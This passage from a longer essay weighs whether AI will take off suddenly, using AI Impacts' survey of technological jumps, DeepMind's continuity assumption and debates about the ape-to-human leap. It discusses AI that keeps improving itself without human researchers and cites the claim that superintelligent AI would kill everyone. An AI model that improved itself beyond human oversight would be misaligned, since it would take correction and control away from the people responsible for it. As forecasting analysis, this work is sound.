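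In Yudkowsky's analogy, *k* is the number of further improvements an AI can make to itself because of each improvement. If *k* is below 1, every burst of progress fizzles out and human researchers have to start the next one, but if it is above 1, the AI keeps improving without them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar idea from I. J. Good in 1959. Good guessed that no machine would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be very little time between having no good machine and having a great many. He was wrong about usefulness, because people found plenty of uses for AI long before it could do research without them.

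The analogy is sound as mathematics, but a threshold need not come as a surprise. If each fission causes an average of *k* more, then below the threshold of *k* = 1 a single fission leads to an average of 1/(1 − *k*) fissions in total. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, so anyone measuring the chains can see the threshold coming. In AI, this would mean tracking how much further progress each improvement produces before human researchers have to step in. Real feedback loops also change as they run. A bomb's chain reaction stops when the bomb blows itself apart, and AI's *k* could fall below 1 again once it has made the easy improvements.

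Economists have tried to measure something close to *k*, called *r*, which is the number of times the efficiency of software doubles when the research effort behind it doubles. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress would speed up by itself whenever *r* was above 1. Shah and colleagues report estimates by Erdil and others that put *r* at 0.83 (standard error 0.15) for chess programs, where the data are best. In four other areas of software, the typical estimate was above 1, but not by enough to rule out chance. These estimates leave out the computing power that experiments need, so they overstate how easily progress could speed up by itself.

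Nuclear reactors also rely on a critical chain reaction, but they did not transform the energy supply in one step. Christiano mentions this when he explains that the bomb was special because the outcome of a war depends heavily on how much energy fits into a small package, while the price of electricity does not. A threshold inside a machine causes a jump in the outside world only if outcomes there depend heavily on the quantity that jumps.

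### The outer limit

In the 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano complained that he was comparing AI with computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and almost everything else, while Yudkowsky was comparing it with nuclear weapons. Christiano called the bomb "the outer limit of what looks plausible" for AI, a case in which someone can spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage over everyone else.

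Even nuclear weapons don't resemble the fast takeoff Yudkowsky has in mind. The Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions in today's dollars. Christiano thought it was no accident that the country that built the bomb was spending more on weapons than any other, about 35% of the world total by his estimate. On this reading, the bomb shows that the richest competitor can buy a sudden lead with a very large project, but it gives less support to the idea that a small team could do the same.

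Christiano asked for any example other than nuclear weapons of a technology with the kind of discontinuous impact that Yudkowsky expected from AI. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, but suspected that gradualists could explain away any example. He asked whether Christiano wanted to explain away the atomic bomb too, since there must be some graph on which it continues the existing trend, such as destruction per dollar spent by the whole weapons industry. The cost figures above are roughly that graph, but AI Impacts did not use them to hide the discontinuity, since it published the 7,000-year jump alongside them.

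As for the other examples that Christiano wanted, AI Impacts had already published a list of candidates.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported the results of the search in April of that year. It covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the team measured a jump:

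size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. For an exponential trend, the team did the same calculation with percentage growth. A jump is *large* if it is at least 100 years ahead.

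For many trends this number means little, because the earlier records are so few or erratic that almost any new one would be far from the line. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend, and the team called those that did *robust*. The printing press shows why this judgment was needed. Book production jumped ahead of its trend at about the time the press appeared, but the data have only one point every 50 or 100 years, and the jumps in nearby centuries were almost as big.

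AI Impacts wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and where they turn up, so it didn't choose its trends at random. It collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering readers a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It then looked for measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data, leaving out silly ones such as the number of live fish in Times Square. It describes the resulting collection as probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps.

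### The ten large jumps

Ten events produced a large and robust jump. The sizes below come mostly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, last substantially revised in 2020.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 |
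| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Highest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
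| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Christiano asked about jumps in impact, and by that standard many of these are weak examples. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable failed after about a month. It needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

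Some famous inventions are missing from the survey's list of jumps, so an invention's importance is not enough to show that it was sudden. Penicillin did not make American deaths from syphilis fall abruptly below their trend, partly because an earlier drug already worked. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the data are poor.

Several of the jumps came from steady progress that the relevant measure had not captured. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew about as fast as the fastest ocean liners would average in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean, so it had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes kept gaining speed and range. By the time one could cover the necessary distance of roughly 1,600 miles, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record reflected sixteen years of improvement all at once.

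The first intercontinental missile worked in much the same way. A missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Grace thinks someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. That makes these cases more useful than the pyramid for thinking about AI. An AI that steadily gets better at a job may have little economic effect until it can do the whole job without help, and then the effect could be sudden, though people tracking its progress would have had some warning.

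### What the base rate is

Grace gives several figures for how common large robust jumps are:

- 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one.
- 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind.
- The average trend had about 0.001 per year, or one in a thousand years.
- On average, 14% of a trend's total progress came from them.

The figures measure different things, and someone could choose among them to support almost any view. At 0.001 per year, a given trend has about a 1% chance of jumping within the next decade. But takeoff is by definition a period of great progress. If we assume that AI will at some point go from human level to far beyond it, and ask whether it will do so in a large jump, the 14% is closer to the probability we need. A single jump can contain more progress than centuries of ordinary years, so jumps make up a much larger share of progress than of time.

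These numbers are probably too high for technology in general, because the team looked where people already suspected a jump. Grace says the 32% could "at best inform an upper bound" on the chance that an arbitrary trend has a large robust jump somewhere in a stretch of its history. Even that bound is rough, since the team covered only part of some trends' histories and may have missed jumps in the rest. About two-thirds of the trends had no large robust jump, even though people had picked them as likely candidates. Still, Grace came away thinking that jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because the team found many where it wasn't looking for them.

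Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, read about each one and judged whether it had progressed abruptly. He counted 12 big discontinuities, or 24%, and guessed that a third of them would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%. A member of AI Impacts replied that the team had properly investigated seven of the technologies Sempere rated as plausibly big jumps, and had found three to be large and robust. At that rate, about five of his 12 would pass, or 10% of the list.

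Sempere's list is less biased, but his judgements are rougher because he often relied on little more than a Wikipedia article. Around 10% per technology is the best starting estimate available, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

A more awkward problem with using any of these rates for AI is that a jump's size in years depends on how slow the trend was beforehand. The *Great Eastern* was about six times as large as the ships before it, which counts as roughly 400 years because ships had been growing by less than half a percent a year. AI trends move far faster. One commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret project that had spent a trillion dollars on AI, at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million. At the rate the computing power behind record-setting AI systems was then growing, this ten-thousandfold leap would have been slightly under four years ahead of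 trend. AI Impacts requires ten years for even a moderate jump. A low rate of 100-year jumps therefore offers little reassurance about AI, where four years of progress at once would be a shock.

### The *Great Eastern*

The same ship also shows how much the measured size of a jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers to Australia without refuelling. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the largest ships of the Royal Navy, since there is no long record for ships in general. On an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead by an old measure of cargo capacity and 407 years ahead by weight.

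But naval ships had not been growing exponentially. Their growth rate was itself rising, and a *hyperbola*, a curve that shoots up to infinity at a definite date, fits them better:

capacity = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here *c* and *d* are constants chosen to fit the data, with *c* negative. Over time, the term in the inner brackets shrinks towards zero and capacity grows without limit. For naval ships, the term reaches zero in about 1869. On this curve, people in 1858 should have expected a ship of any size within 11 years. The *Great Eastern* was therefore 11 years ahead of its time, as a ship a hundred times larger would have been. Measured by weight, the *Great Eastern* was 13 years ahead. The hyperbola also removes all eleven jumps that AI Impacts had found in the Royal Navy's cargo figures.

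The better fit did not make better predictions. It implied that ships would become infinitely large in 1869, but more than forty years passed before anyone built a ship with a greater gross tonnage than the Great Eastern. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere had separately found that the ship was about 40 years ahead of others by length. The same ship can therefore be 400, 40 or 11 years early, depending on the measure and the trend used. It lost money for years and never filled its cargo holds, until a new owner used it to lay the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

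This matters for AI because many models of recursive self-improvement also produce hyperbolic growth. Almost nothing counts as a jump near the end of a hyperbolic curve, because the curve already predicts very rapid growth. If AI follows such a curve, people will experience a fast takeoff even though every new system is on trend, so the absence of jumps is no reason to expect a slow takeoff.

### Jumps and growth rates

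After a jump, progress can return to its old rate from a higher starting point (a *level shift*) or continue at a new rate (a *slope change*). The difference matters for takeoff because a slope change means more fast progress will follow.

Fifteen of AI Impacts' trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record for the warmest superconductor went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to 5.7 degrees a year. The airspeed record went from rising 16 mph a year to 129 mph a year after a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it in 1956. Grace suggests that someone who sees a jump should expect a good chance of further fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

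Part of the pattern may come from the method. When growth speeds up, the team at first compares new records with the old, slower rate, and begins a new trend only after two jumps in a row. The first record of a faster era will therefore often look like a jump, even if progress within that era is smooth. Also, fourteen in fifteen is the share of trends with a slope change that had a jump at the same time, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often a slope change follows. The survey has clear cases where none did. For example, after the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

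Only two of the trends, chess and image recognition, were about AI, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. In image recognition, a neural network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, which led many researchers to take up deep learning. Its error rate was only a few years ahead of the trend, although the trend had just two earlier years of data. AlexNet changed people's beliefs about AI much more than it changed the trend in error rates, and a change in beliefs can redirect a whole field's effort. Two cases are too few to tell whether progress in AI is smoother than in other technologies.

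### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

In 2025 the survey became part of the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's safety plan. Shah and colleagues, most of them at the company, base the plan on five assumptions about how AI will develop. One of these, *approximate continuity*, is that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. If this is right, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of systems and fix what fails before the next one arrives, so they don't need methods that would work on an arbitrarily powerful AI. The plan can cope with some surprises, as long as they are rare, moderate in size and confined to narrow skills.

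The assumption is that capabilities grow smoothly relative to research effort, which is compatible with very fast growth in calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, that effort could grow enormously within months, and capabilities could shoot up with it. Shah and colleagues consider this plausible and admit that it would leave very little time to react. They hope that AI can also do much of the safety work, so that each step still gets about as much thought. The paper is therefore not an argument against a fast takeoff as people usually understand it.

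Their evidence begins with the base rate of jumps, which should be low in heavily researched fields. Thousands of researchers working on a goal divide it into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough in one rarely advances the whole very far because the others hold it back. To check this against history, they cite AI Impacts' search, which they describe as covering measures that people were trying to improve.

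The survey supports them less directly than this suggests, because it measured jumps against time, while the assumption is about jumps relative to effort. The two measures can differ, as they did when the Manhattan Project suddenly increased spending on explosives. Grace also listed whether effort makes jumps rarer as a question the team had not yet answered.

Some indirect evidence supports them. The team sorted its measures by how close they came to the purpose of the activity. The 16 that described a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more. The six that came closer to how well a product did its job averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps was large. General AI capability is more like the second group, though six trends are a small sample.

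Shah and colleagues also use data from AI, which bears more directly on their claim. Scores on broad collections of tests are fairly predictable from the computing power used in training. In an analysis they cite, Owen could predict such scores for a tenfold increase in computing power with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but Shah's team found only a few cases where a new model went from guessing to over 90% correct. In the two cases they describe, the new model was trained with about ten times the computing power of the previous one or more, so a model in between might have shown a gradual rise.

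Shah and colleagues also raise a doubt that favors Yudkowsky's view. Researchers can often make a sudden improvement look smooth by scoring the answers differently, for instance by giving partial credit. But they tend to find the smooth measure after the jump has happened, and users care about whether the answer is right. Shah and colleagues accept that choosing the measure this way may be hindsight bias.

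### Whether AI belongs in the class

All of this assumes that AI is similar enough to ships, bridges and explosives for their history to be a guide. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews reasons to think that AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can, is too different. One reason is that software is easy to copy. Once someone has built one human-level AI, they can run a great many copies, which is not true of atomic bombs. AI Impacts replies that all software is like this and that a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse, so copying can amplify a jump but not create one.

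AI Impacts answers the argument from recursive self-improvement in a similar way. Feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else, so we need a special reason to expect this one to do so. AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing, "but not decisively so", and said that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth would make the case strong. Such models now exist, so this reply is weaker than it was when AI Impacts wrote it, although the models' results depend on quantities such as *r*, which nobody has measured well.

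Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the base rate might not apply to a sufficiently new approach to building AI, which could bring new problems and a different rate of progress. If such an approach emerged, they would have to rethink their whole plan.

One of Sempere's readers rejected the whole exercise. He argued that any development can be made to look continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables, which is no comfort to the people it overwhelms. He asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not explained the jumps away, since he had found twelve. That is a fair defence of his count, but the reader was right that people get warning from a trend only if they are following it.

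Sempere thought that AI might be different, so he raised his estimate for a large robust jump from about 10% to 30%, though he admitted that he had no principled way of choosing the number. This at least separates the starting estimate, based on the history of other technologies, from the adjustment for facts about AI, the size of which other people can dispute.

Yudkowsky's position is harder to support with the bomb as a precedent. He told Christiano that he expects AGI to be different, and that if it were just like nuclear weapons he would not be so much more worried about it. A low base rate of jumps among earlier technologies therefore does not refute his view, because he denies that AI belongs in that class. But the bomb is in that class too, and the less AI resembles earlier technologies, the less we can infer from any of them about how fast it will arrive.

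## From apes to humans

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago. Human brains are now three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have most of the same parts, yet only humans have science, industry and spacecraft. Yudkowsky considers this one of the most important precedents for a fast takeoff, and he later read AlphaGo Zero as support for the same view. Human evolution produced general intelligence itself, so it avoids a weakness of the atomic bomb as a precedent, which is that AI may be too different from explosives for their history to be a guide.

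### A small change with a large effect

The basic argument is that evolution made modest changes to an ape's brain and produced a species with enormously more power over the world. AI developers make modest changes to their systems all the time, so one of those changes could bring a similar leap. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the impact.

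Humans evolved from an ancestor they share with chimpanzees, not from chimpanzees themselves. Chimpanzees have been evolving for just as long since then, so they are only a stand-in for that ancestor.

It is also unclear how small the change was. Econlib's *The Social Learning Animal*, a review of a book by the biologist Kevin Laland, quotes him as writing that human brains have been "structurally reorganized" as well as enlarged. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, takes up a larger share of the brain and has more direct connections to other regions.

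Yudkowsky has given different weight to brain size at different times. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he wrote that the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains "tells us very little", because most of what separates the two species is almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. If enlarging that brain had been enough to make a human, he argued, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, since strong selection can change an organ's size quickly.

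In 2025 Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Its online supplement includes *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, which puts more emphasis on size and describes the human brain as a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware. They suggest that a model three or four times larger might be enough for a comparable leap in AI, but allow that it might instead take a new design and a decade of research.

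We can partly check the version about size. By the supplement's figures, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, which came four years later, is 1.8 trillion. GPT-4 was therefore about 1,200 times as large, which amounts to five fourfold increases. The models improved greatly, but none of those increases produced a difference like the one between chimpanzees and humans, so a fourfold increase in size is not enough in general. This test doesn't count against the 2013 version, which attributes the crucial change to algorithms, but nobody can say which change to an AI system would correspond to it, or whether that change would be small.

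The supplement treats the human case as evidence of a threshold effect, like the point at which a nuclear chain reaction starts to sustain itself. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know what the threshold was. It could have been communication, abstract thought or a mixture of many abilities that all had to be good enough at once. They also write that their main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, only on AI improving until it surpasses people. They use the ape case mainly to argue for acting early, since our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and then covered the rest in two days.

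### Returns on better brains

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky used human evolution to answer a more precise question, whether each improvement in intelligence is harder to get than the last. If it were, self-improving AI would soon slow down. He gave two main reasons to think that evolution had not run into this problem by the time it reached humans.

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection should favour a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for other uses, such as the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

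The second comes from the mathematics of how mutations spread. If a mutation raises its carriers' average number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s*, in a population of *N*, then approximately:

chance of spreading to everyone = 2s

generations needed = 2 ln(N) ÷ s

In a population of 10,000 with a generation of 25 years, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading to everyone and needs about 46,000 years to do it. With an advantage of 0.01%, the chance falls to 0.02% and the time rises to 4.6 million years, about two-thirds of the time since the split from chimpanzees. If each improvement had brought so little benefit, there could not have been a long series of them, each depending on the one before. The returns to better thinking therefore cannot have fallen very far, as long as the benefit came from better thinking.

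Yudkowsky recognised a gap here, because an improvement can help its carriers reproduce without making them much better at solving problems. For instance, if people prefer mates who seem slightly cleverer, a tiny gain in intelligence could lead to many more children. An AI improving its own design would not benefit in this way.

He concluded that human intelligence had grown at a steady or slightly accelerating rate under steady pressure from natural selection. If the mind itself takes over the role of natural selection, each improvement makes it better at finding the next one, so steady progress should become explosive. This argument relies on the absence of a sudden leap in human history. The suddenness comes entirely from recursive self-improvement. The fossils only help to estimate how strong that feedback loop might be, and only indirectly, because what is hard for natural selection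 may be easy for an engineer, and vice versa.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano published his answer to the ape argument in 2018. His explanation, that evolution was not selecting for the abilities that made humans powerful, goes as follows:

1. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on designing technology, doing science or building up culture. Simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for millions of years.
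2. Natural selection cannot look ahead to skills that will pay off many generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge, even when their group gains a lot.
3. When a species or its surroundings change, a neglected skill can suddenly become valuable. Selection then picks up the easy gains in a rush.
4. AI developers select for usefulness all the time. If a simple change would make their systems much more useful, they will adopt it as soon as they can, so there should be no large store of neglected gains waiting for them.

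By analogy, a car maker that had never paid attention to fuel consumption could cut it sharply in the first year that petrol became expensive, but one that had competed on fuel consumption for decades could not, because it would already have made the easy improvements.

This explanation limits how strongly the human case can support the view that intelligence naturally improves in jumps. Suppose that, before looking at human history, someone thought there was a 50% chance that evolution would neglect these skills and then pick them up in a rush. She would have expected at least a 50% chance of a leap, even if intelligence improves smoothly when it is selected for directly. The likelihood ratio in favour of natural jumps can therefore be at most 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. If she had given the explanation only a 10% chance, the limit would be 10. Yudkowsky objected that theories built to explain away the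 few awkward data points often don't deserve a high probability.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Christiano himself notes that the training of a single AI system can shift from ignoring a skill to favouring it, much as evolution did. He claims that this doesn't happen to the field as a whole, because people in it are always looking for whatever makes AI more useful.

### Ngo's critique

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He focused on culture, because so much intellectual work consists of absorbing other people's knowledge and adding to it. As Ngo understood it, Christiano's reply requires that simple changes exist that would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. It also requires that developers continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo very roughly estimated the probability of the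 first at 50% and the second at 30%. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 15%.

If Christiano's reply fails, the ape case becomes evidence for a fast takeoff again, but a single case isn't enough to make one 85% likely. Ngo moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff while writing the essay, because his arguments were speculative and covered a small part of the question.

On the first point, he compared three explanations for why other animals have so little culture:

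| Explanation | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | A skill can quickly become valuable once others are good enough |
| Culture would be useful, but evolution does not select for it directly | 45% | Christiano's reply is right about evolution |
| Culture is too complex to evolve without those other skills | 15% | Developers may be able to add a skill quickly once its prerequisites exist |

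The first and third explanations both favour a fast takeoff, and together they get 55%. Ngo doubted the second partly because evolution has solved similar problems. Language is useless without a listener, and a speaker may lie or get nothing in return. But many animals help each other, and this behaviour can start among relatives and spread from there, as Laland thinks language did. However, Ngo found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

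Ngo was more sceptical that developers will notice every simple improvement. He pointed out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described the networks' limitations in their book *Perceptrons*. He also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee.

The history of neural networks is weaker support than it seems. AlexNet, which brought them back into favour, was only a few years ahead of the trend. A field can neglect a good idea for decades and still not see a huge jump when it returns to the idea, perhaps because the idea doesn't work well until other things have improved.

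Ngo replied to this kind of point that AI differs from other technologies, because people choose only the broad outline of a neural network and training does most of the design. He drew three consequences:

- Computing power keeps growing while people miss an insight. If the insight works better with more computing power, finding it late will produce a bigger jump.
- Developers don't understand in detail how their systems work, so they are more likely to miss something important.
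- Developers may be unable to train directly for the abilities they want. They might train on whatever they can easily measure and hope that it leads to something more general, and then general intelligence would be a by-product, as it was for evolution.

Finding an insight late produces a larger discontinuity only if the insight helps large systems more than small ones. If it makes all computing power ten times as effective, and computing power grows by a fixed percentage each year, the insight is worth the same number of years of progress whenever it arrives.

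The third is more serious, because it suggests that developers could want usefulness and still select for something else. But developers can see how useful the resulting system is, and they can abandon a training method that doesn't produce useful systems. People can also fill in for an AI's missing abilities, as Ngo acknowledged, so an incomplete system can still be very valuable, whereas an animal in the wild has no such help.

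### Yudkowsky's answer about generality

Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless because their intelligence isn't general. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and evolution never selected any animal for skill in all of these fields. It selected people who could chip stone axes, make water pouches and outwit each other, and brains that were good at those tasks turned out to be able to build nuclear plants too.

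He conceded that generality should develop somewhat differently when people aim for it, but he thought the human case still revealed something about intelligence itself. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and they have to be useful to the animals that carry them. If humans gained so many abilities at once, there must be some fairly small addition to an ape's brain that unlocks them together. Christiano's reply explains why evolution took so long to find that addition, but it doesn't show that developers will get the benefits gradually.

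This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the ape case altogether, but a weaker one to the prediction that AI will be widely useful before it becomes that general. In 2021 Yudkowsky himself described another route to usefulness. He said that GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned many Atari games, had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". They were not as smart as a chimpanzee, but they had learned so many patterns from so much data that they could handle more tasks of certain kinds. He could not rule out that such systems would have a huge economic impact, but saw no particular reason to expect them to double the world economy before somebody built the deeper kind of intelligence.

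Whether or not they are shallow, the models that followed GPT-3 became useful in many occupations and now help with AI research. The intermediate stages between apes and humans, by contrast, produced no science. This comparison favours Christiano because it suggests that selecting for usefulness produces useful intermediate stages. But the world economy has not yet doubled within a four-year period, and the deeper kind of intelligence could still arrive before it does.

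### Culture as a one-time gain

Hanson also accepts that humans made an extraordinary gain, but attributes it to the accumulation of culture. Once people could reliably pass on what they had learned, discoveries built up from one generation to the next. A species can start doing this only once, so an AI that is somewhat cleverer than people shouldn't be expected to make the same gain.

This fits Hanson's broader view of history, which Yudkowsky quoted in 2013. Hanson identified perhaps four transitions to faster growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. He expected the next transition to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. Hanson's reading therefore implies that no single system will leap ahead of the rest, but not that AI will change the world slowly.

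There is good evidence that culture matters this much. Psychologists who gave the same tests to young children and chimpanzees found that the children were far better at learning from others but about as good as the chimpanzees at dealing with space, quantities and physical causes. Even in the simplest foraging societies, people depend on tools and knowledge that no one could have worked out alone.

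Yudkowsky took the argument seriously, noting that the more we credit nuclear weapons to writing and a large population, the less we can credit them to better individual brains. But he thought the causes worked together. In his view, even if chimpanzees could share skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years.

He also doubted that humans have gained all they can from sharing knowledge. They still have to explain things to each other in words, whereas AI systems could copy themselves and transfer skills whole. Humans might be only 1% of the way past the threshold. But he recognised that going from no accumulation to a little could matter far more than going from a little to a lot. Every gain is in some sense a one-time gain, since something like the steam engine can only be invented once, and he saw no reason for such gains to run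 out at the human level. He accepted that it would be hard to settle the matter from growth records alone.

Today's AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have had much of humanity's accumulated knowledge from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that, for this reason, language and science may not act as thresholds for AI. If culture was the main cause of the human leap, AI already has part of that gain.

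Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* gives a more detailed version of the cultural argument. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general.) An animal's brain learns through billions of small steps during its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies, because genes preserve almost none of it. Humans reduced this loss by teaching their successors, and their abilities increased sharply. According to Pope, AI training doesn't waste nearly as much learning, so AI developers have no comparable gain to discover. If we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause doesn't apply to AI, we should stop using evolution to forecast AI at all.

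In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit disputed the first condition. Animals have many ways of passing on information without genes, including imitation and changes to their surroundings such as beaver dams. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of a monkey's brain respond both when it makes a hand movement and when it sees another make the same one, which looks like an excellent basis for imitation. Kulveit asked why evolution had left this gain unused if passing on more knowledge was such an easy one.

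He suggested that the crucial event may have been the start of cultural evolution, in which ideas spread, vary and compete across many brains. This second search for useful discoveries is much faster than genetic evolution, and it could have begun abruptly. He imagined a world in which repeating exactly the right 128 bits casts a powerful spell. An animal there could be very able to learn from its parents and still gain nothing until it stumbled on those bits.

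The spell is only an illustration, and Kulveit was also sceptical of strong conclusions in favour of a discontinuity. He argued that nobody knows enough about the human case to declare it irrelevant. That is a fair objection to Pope, but it also weakens the original ape argument, because claiming that AI might repeat the leap requires knowing what caused it.

### How abrupt the change was

What researchers know about the timing makes the leap look less like a single event. These dates are approximate:

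| Development | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Split from the ancestors of chimpanzees | 7 million |
| Brains begin to grow to nearly four times their size | 3 million |
| Early stone tools | Over 2.5 million |
| Early use of fire | 1.5 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 |
| Main spread out of Africa | 55,000 |
| Farming | 12,000 |
| Writing | Over 5,000 |
| Industry | 200 |

If brains had grown at a constant rate, they would have grown by about a thousandth of one per cent per generation. *Homo sapiens* then lived without farming for the first 96% of its existence. One of Kulveit's readers argued that early *Homo sapiens* had only a moderate advantage over its relatives, and that something fundamentally different more likely began with farming. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, so a lucky mutation is unlikely to have caused it.

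The slow start also makes it hard to separate the brain from culture. Laland attributes the growth of the brain to feedback between the two, in which culture made larger brains more valuable and larger brains allowed more culture. In an interview with Edge, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gave the example of fire. People have no inborn ability to make it, but once they learned to pass on fire-making and cooking, natural selection favoured smaller stomachs and teeth. Modern humans are therefore partly a product of culture, so we can't tell from their brains alone what started culture. Kulveit compared that inference to looking at a chihuahua and concluding that its wolf ancestors must have been unusually loyal.

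A gradual change in the brain could still have had an abrupt effect. Ngo cited work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately people copy skills from each other. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill dies out at the first failure, it lasts on average for

1 ÷ (1 − p)

generations, counting the inventor's. That is 10 generations when *p* is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. As with a nuclear chain reaction just below the critical point, small improvements matter more and more as *p* approaches 100%. But some skills are easier to copy than others. A population could have become reliable at making axes long before it was reliable at building boats, which would have spread the gains over a longer period.

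Even so, brain size grew slowly, stone tools improved slowly, and most of the growth in population and power over nature came after the last large changes to the brain.

### Converting evolution into years of AI research

People who call the human leap sudden usually mean that it was sudden by evolutionary standards. To apply this to AI, someone has to convert evolutionary time into research time. The simplest method is to assume that the leap would take up the same share of each history:

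equivalent time = length of the leap ÷ length of evolution × years of AI research

AI research is about 71 years old, if we count from the 1955 proposal for the workshop that gave the field its name. Animals have been evolving for around 500 million years, and the human line separated from chimpanzees 7 million years ago. Those 7 million years are 1.4% of the time animals have been evolving, and 1.4% of 71 years is almost exactly one year.

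That sounds like a forecast of a one-year takeoff, but the result depends on where one starts each clock:

| Start of the leap | Evolution starts with the first primates (65 million years ago) | Evolution starts with animals (500 million) | Evolution starts with life (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | Nearly 8 years | 1 year | About 6 weeks |
| *Homo sapiens* | 4 months | 2 weeks | 2 days |
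| Farming | 5 days | 15 hours | 2 hours |

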